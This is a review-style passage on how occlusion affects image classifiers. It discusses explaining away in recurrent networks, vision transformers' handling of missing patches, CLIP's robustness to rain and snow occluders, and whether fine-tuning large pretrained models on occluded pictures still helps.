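In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) examined what occlusion training changes inside a network. They are not the team that studied adversarial distortions. They made greyscale pictures in which one item partly covered another, using four classes: T-shirts, pullovers, bags and ankle boots.

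Networks trained only on pictures with 50–75% of the target hidden did better on unoccluded targets than on new pictures like those they had trained on. Networks trained on clean pictures lost about 20 points when tested on pictures with 10–60% of the target hidden. Because the levels of occlusion differed, these results don't give a precise measure of the asymmetry.

Its direction isn't very surprising, since removing the occluder reveals more evidence and takes away a distraction. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, found something similar with digits covered by fragments of other digits. One of their networks, trained only on covered digits, misclassified 29.6% of heavily covered digits but 0.3% of clean ones. A version with smaller filters did no better on clean digits (79.4% error) than on heavily covered ones (75.6%), probably because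 it had learned little about digits.

Training on extreme occlusion can make a network more accurate on occluded images than on unoccluded ones, even when it has learned something useful. Körschens and colleagues kept VGG-16 frozen and trained new final layers only on visible squares 16 pixels wide. One version correctly classified 55.2% of unoccluded vehicles and 65.2% of vehicles with 60–80% of their area hidden by white boxes. It had adapted to pictures that were mostly blank, so seeing more of the vehicle did not help.

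Kang and colleagues trained five networks on clean pictures and five of the same design on occluded ones, then compared their internal responses. They used linear regression to predict each layer's responses in one network from the same layer's responses in another, and measured similarity as the correlation between predicted and actual responses on new pictures. They used the similarity between networks that differed only in their random starting points as a benchmark for the highest similarity to expect.

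On clean pictures, the similarity between networks trained with and without occlusion almost reached the benchmark. On occluded pictures the networks differed clearly, and the difference grew towards the higher layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that retraining only the top layers may often be enough. This fits the large gains Körschens and colleagues got with VGG-16 frozen.

At first sight, this looks like evidence that the network has memorised the occluder. A detector for the familiar occluder would change the network's responses only when the occluder is present, whereas learning new parts of the object should also change its responses to clean images.

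But the result is compatible with either explanation, because the similarity measure could easily miss such a change. In clean pictures, a boot's toe and heel usually appear together, so responses to one can predict responses to the other. A network that relies on the toe could therefore look much like one that uses both, unless something covers the toe.

### Using the occluder to explain what is missing

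Recognising the occluder can also help a network recognise the object behind it. If a network identifies a bag in front of a pullover, it can attribute the missing sleeve and the unexpected handle to the bag, rather than count them as evidence against "pullover". Kang and colleagues call this explaining away. The occluder model in a CompositionalNet is less specific, since it only has to detect that something other than the target covers a position.

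Researchers tested for explaining away in recurrent networks, which process a picture over several steps. Some networks had to name only the object behind, while others had to name the object in front at one step and the object behind at the next. Almost all the recurrent designs recognised the object behind better when they had to name the front one first. Naming the object behind first gave no comparable advantage in recognising the one in front, which was fully visible, so the extra training labels alone do not explain the benefit.

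The strongest evidence that the network uses information about the occluder, rather than just storing it, comes from an experiment that altered its internal state. After the first step, the team replaced that state with one from the same network looking at a different picture. The object behind was identical in both pictures, but the front object differed in class, orientation or both. The replacement made the network significantly worse at recognising the object behind and had little effect on its recognition of the front object. The drop was largest when the team replaced the state of the lower layers.

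Feedforward networks, which process a picture in a single pass, also did better when they had to name the front object at an earlier layer than the object behind, so the benefit does not require recurrence. Without that ordering, a deep feedforward network still did nearly as well overall as the best recurrent one. These results conflict with earlier claims such as that of *Beyond core object recognition* (Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues, 2019), which found an "essential role" for recurrent processing under occlusion. Its computer models were AlexNet and a recurrent ResNet, which differ in more than recurrence.

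Kang and colleagues found the same ordering effect in a network modelled on the primate visual system, using rendered three-dimensional objects from ten classes. People showed a related effect, correctly identifying the hidden item in 76.5% of trials after a preview of the occluder and in 72.5% after a preview of a random item. However, only 41 of the 182 participants passed the quality checks.

Explaining away falls somewhere between robustness and memorisation. A network that does it has learned something about the occluder, as in occluder memorisation, but uses that knowledge to interpret the visible parts of the target. How far this skill generalises depends on which occluders the network can recognise. In the clothing experiments, the occluders came from the same four classes as the targets, so the networks had learned to recognise every kind they met. Kang and colleagues did not test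 them on other kinds of occluder, such as umbrellas or fences.

Ordinary occlusion training also provides no labels for the occluder. This makes it closer to the condition in which networks classified only the object behind, and those networks mostly did worse. It is an open question whether training with Cutout or pasted objects leads a classifier to explain occluders away without such labels.

The same intervention could help to answer this question. Researchers could show a trained classifier the same target behind a familiar occluder and behind an unseen one, with identical masks, and swap the internal states layer by layer. If moving the state from the familiar picture into the unfamiliar one restored the right answer, the failure would come from how the earlier layers handled the new fill. This would be good evidence that the network had memorised its training occluders, provided that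 a network trained without occlusion did not show the same effect. Testing whether the network uses the arrangement of parts would require a different pair of pictures, with the same visible parts in different positions, and none of these studies has compared internal responses in that way.

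## Do large pretrained models still need occluded training images?

Large pretrained models handle occlusion better than older networks, but they still benefit from occluded training images when much of the object is hidden. For example, when grey patches covered 80% of the picture, fine-tuning DINOv2 on similar pictures raised its accuracy from about 10% to 42%. Pretraining makes such gains harder to interpret, because nobody can be sure which occluders were in the pretraining data.

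CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match about 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. A collection that large is bound to include dogs behind fences and cars behind trees. Mintun and colleagues' noise experiments suggest that even a small share of such pictures could make an occluder familiar to the model, and no one can check hundreds of millions of pictures to rule that out.

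Some pretraining already includes artificial occlusion. In masked image modelling, a program hides patches of a picture and the network learns to predict what they contained. Gijzen and colleagues attribute much of the robustness of vision transformers to this kind of self-supervised pretraining. Such pretraining complicates the transfer ratio, because the baseline is supposed to be a network without occlusion training. If a pretrained model gains little from training on black squares, it may have already learned to handle occlusion during pretraining.

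### Why missing patches are an easy test for transformers

Much of vision transformers' reputation for robustness comes from an experiment in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021). Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues divided each ImageNet picture into 196 squares and blacked some out at random. With half the squares gone, a small transformer called DeiT-S still classified 70% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for a ResNet50 of similar size. A larger version, DeiT-B, classified 37% correctly with 90% of the squares gone.

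The test was easier for these transformers because the squares matched the 16-by-16-pixel patches into which they divide their input. As with Swin and solid occluders, the network could ignore the blank patches and use the clean ones. If the mask were shifted by half a patch in both directions, each input patch would overlap four mask squares, and with half the squares black, only one patch in 16 would stay completely clean.

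When Naseer and colleagues shifted the masks, most transformers kept their lead over ResNet50, but the largest one, ViT-L, lost a lot of accuracy. The lead also shrank considerably when the black squares were much larger. Mask alignment therefore explains only part of the result.

Training also explains some of DeiT's tolerance of missing patches. Its standard recipe includes CutMix and Random Erasing, while the ResNet50 had no comparable augmentation, so the comparison was partly between networks with and without occlusion training. The network's design still mattered, since DeiT models trained without augmentation on pictures with altered textures also tolerated missing patches better than a ResNet50 trained on such pictures. More occlusion training can help a transformer further. *MixPro* (2023), which mixes training pictures using masks, improved DeiT-S at every severity of the missing-patch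 test.

Another experiment suggests that ResNet50 failed partly because of the black areas themselves. Naseer and colleagues shrank whole pictures and placed them in the corner of a black frame, so nothing covered the object. ResNet50 scored 5.4% and DeiT-S 62.9%.

The DeiT models also handled shuffled patches well, which suggests that they tolerate missing patches by relying more on many local features than on reconstructing the object's layout. Real occluders remain harder for transformers. Swin lost about 30 points on heavily occluded IRUO photographs, and the April 2026 preprint on naturalistic occlusion found that training on geometric shapes did not solve the problem.

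### Solid and scattered occluders

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested several CLIP models on 18 types of military vehicle. They covered between 0% and 100% of each picture with grey, in steps of 5%. Some occluders were large and solid, such as a screen sliding across from the left or six vertical bars. Others were scattered, such as rain streaks or snow dots one to three pixels wide.

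The robustness score is the average accuracy over all severities divided by the accuracy on unoccluded images. One of the stronger models scored 79% with the sliding screen and 81% with the bars, but only 60% with snow and 62% with rain. With 80% of the picture covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points with bars and 60.2 points with rain.

Scattered occluders also separated the architectures most clearly. A convolutional CLIP model and a transformer had the same clean accuracy, 34.8%, but scored 38% and 60% on snow. They scored almost the same on the sliding screen, at 72% and 75%. This comparison is fairer than the one between DeiT and ResNet50 because both models came from the original CLIP project. A fine pattern disturbs nearly every local feature that a convolutional network computes, while a transformer can compare distant patches even in its first layers and give the damaged ones less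 weight.

van Woerden and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on 16 pictures per vehicle type, without adding occluders. They either trained a new classification layer on top of the frozen model or adjusted the whole network. "Zero-shot" in the table means that the model used only the class names and had no training on these vehicles. The average accuracies are the published robustness scores multiplied by clean accuracy.

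| Training | Clean accuracy | Robustness score, snow | Average accuracy, snow | Robustness score, screen | Average accuracy, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% | 76.0% | 42% |
| New classification layer | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30% | 73.9% | 62% |
| Whole network | 93.3% | 44.5% | 42% | 75.4% | 70% |

Fine-tuning the whole network raised the model's average accuracy in snow by about 12 points. Its robustness score still fell, making it look worse at handling snow, because clean accuracy rose even more. But training only the classification layer did lower accuracy when snow covered 30% of the picture, from 49.1% for the zero-shot model to 43.1%.

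van Woerden and colleagues recommend training on occluders that resemble real ones, but they did not test this. Their results show that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a weakness to scattered occluders, without showing that occluded training images would fix it.

### Multimodal models without added occlusion training

*Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models with 27 people on pictures partly hidden by circles. Between 7% and 100% of each picture was visible, and people saw it for a fifth of a second before choosing one of 16 categories. Vision-language models matched or beat people on heavily occluded pictures, while most vision-only models did much worse.

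A vision-only model trained on more than 100 million pictures also beat people, so the models' advantage over people may come largely from the amount of training data rather than from language. People probably also did worse because their viewing time was brief.

Vision-only models often wrongly answered "clock" or "bottle". The circular masks resemble features of those objects, so this looks like data interference. Vision-language models made more sensible mistakes, such as confusing dogs with bears, so their advantage may come partly from being less easily misled by circles. Even so, the two most human-like models agreed with people on which categories they confused only about half as much as people agreed with one another.

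Naming a partly hidden object is easier than understanding what is hidden. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced O-Bench, a set of 4,588 questions about 1,365 pictures with artificially added occluders. The questions ask whether something covers an object, how much of it is hidden, or what the complete object looks like. One asks how many tyres a partly hidden truck has.

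All 22 multimodal models did worse than people, and many were near chance at judging whether an object was partly covered. Their answers about the complete object also became much less accurate as more of it was hidden. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and only three people provided the human baseline, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the gap today. However, they show that a model can recognise objects well without being good at working out their hidden parts, a skill closer to what object-structure learning requires.

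The tests from 2026 are narrower. Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026), in *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, covered a cartoon ape with random triangles that imitate foliage. They argue that even recognition methods designed for partial occlusion would do poorly here, because those methods need larger visible regions. Their proposed remedy needs no occluded training images. It aligns and averages frames from a video of the moving object, since parts hidden in one frame may be visible in another. This cut classification errors by 68% at about 90% coverage.

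Other remedies generate the missing content. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) uses a multimodal model's description of the hidden parts to guide an image generator, then classifies the completed object with CLIP. In robotics, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-Occ* that leading models that turn pictures and instructions into actions did substantially worse under occlusion. Generating a second view of the scene improved their performance.

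### Does fine-tuning on occluded pictures still help?

The clearest evidence that large pretrained models still need occluded training images comes from a 2025 thesis version of the OASIC work, in which Gijzen and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 to distinguish 29 types of tank. The table shows accuracy with grey occluders in both training and testing.

| Fine-tuning pictures | Nothing covered | 50% covered | 80% covered |
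|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.7% | 40.1% | 10.1% |
| 0–20% covered | 78.0% | 57.5% | 12.2% |
| 0–90% covered | 68.3% | 57.0% | 42.0% |
| Always 80% covered | 19.0% | 33.5% | 40.7% |

Training on lightly covered pictures helped considerably at 50% coverage but hardly at all at 80%. The model trained only on heavily covered pictures did worse when the whole tank was visible, so even a large pretrained model can adapt too closely to one level of occlusion. With only 41 test pictures, small differences are unreliable, but the gain of about 32 points at 80% coverage is too large to dismiss.

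Gijzen and colleagues also trained models on images occluded by vegetation and tested them on smoke and rubble. Averaged over all severities, these models were more accurate than models trained on clean images by about 13 points on vegetation, 7 on smoke and 10 on rubble. A model that had learned to handle only vegetation would not have improved this much on the other two. However, the masks came from the same generator and each model was tested at the severity it had trained on, so only the fill was new. A transfer ratio can't be calculated because the thesis has no models trained on smoke or rubble.

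Mallick and colleagues collected 300 photographs with real occlusion, three for each of 100 classes. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ConvNeXt and Swin models on pictures with labelled object parts. They compared the two diffusion methods described earlier with simpler ones, such as blacking out about half of an object's parts.

| Fine-tuning method | ConvNeXt | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 82.0% | 77.0% |
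| Parts blacked out | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Parts replaced from another picture | 87.9% | 86.3% |
| CutMix | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| Parts repainted by the diffusion model | 87.1% | 89.2% |
| Diffusion features added | 90.1% | 88.1% |

Every method beat the baseline, but the differences between methods are mostly too small to rank them, because an accuracy near 88% on 300 photographs has a standard error of about 2 points. The repainted pictures contain no visible occluder, yet they helped about as much as pictures with parts blacked out. At least some of the improvement may therefore come from training on more varied objects instead of learning to handle occluders.

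Swin's large gains should also be treated with caution. Blacking out parts of the training images added 11 points on the real photographs but less than 1 point when black patches hid 80% of each ImageNet picture, even though that test was much closer to the training. An unusually weak baseline run could produce that pattern. CutMix's gains here also conflict with its small losses on IRUO, which had far more test pictures. The diffusion features complicate the comparison further because the diffusion model learned from billions of web images, which may have included plenty of real occlusion.

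### Does painting every occluder grey avoid memorisation?

Painting occluders grey, as OASIC does, makes them resemble the ones its classifiers trained on, but the program has to find them first. It uses DINOv2 to compute a feature vector for each patch of the test picture and compares it with those of patches from clean reference photographs, one per class. For a test patch p and reference patches r, the anomaly score is

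score(p) = min over r of [1 − cos(p, r)]

The cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction, so a patch that resembles any reference patch gets a low score. A bush in front of a car should get a high score. The program smooths the scores into a map, chooses the threshold that best separates high values from low ones, and paints everything above it grey. The average of the map is the estimate of severity.

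In the tank experiments, most of the benefit came from the grey paint. The full method averaged 42.6% over all severities, while grey paint with a single classifier trained on 0–90% coverage averaged 41.8%. Choosing a classifier by severity helped mainly on lightly covered pictures.

Painting the occluder grey and using a classifier trained on grey patches also compared well with training on the actual occluder. On vegetation, Gijzen and colleagues got 39.5% with this method and 39.2% with a classifier trained on vegetation. On smoke, the figures were 43.7% and 35.5%. A classifier that has memorised grey patches can therefore handle new occluders, provided that something else locates them first so that they can be painted grey.

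This moves the generalisation problem to the detector. The detector cannot memorise occluders, because it never trains on any, but it depends on the occluder looking different from the reference objects. The next table shows its results on cars. Each percentage is the chance that a randomly chosen covered pixel gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen visible one, so guessing would give 50%.

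| Share of picture covered | Vegetation | Smoke | Rubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| 80% | 66.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |

At 80% coverage, the detector was only slightly better than guessing on rubble. On vegetation, it did worse than a segmentation model prompted to find vegetation (73.9%). Mistakes are also harmful at this coverage, because painting over a visible part of the object removes some of the little evidence left.

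One car parked in front of another should be the hardest case for the detector. The nearer car's doors and wheels would resemble the reference patches, so the program might leave them unpainted and give the classifier clear evidence for the wrong model of car. Gijzen and colleagues tested only vegetation, smoke and rubble, which look very different from a car.
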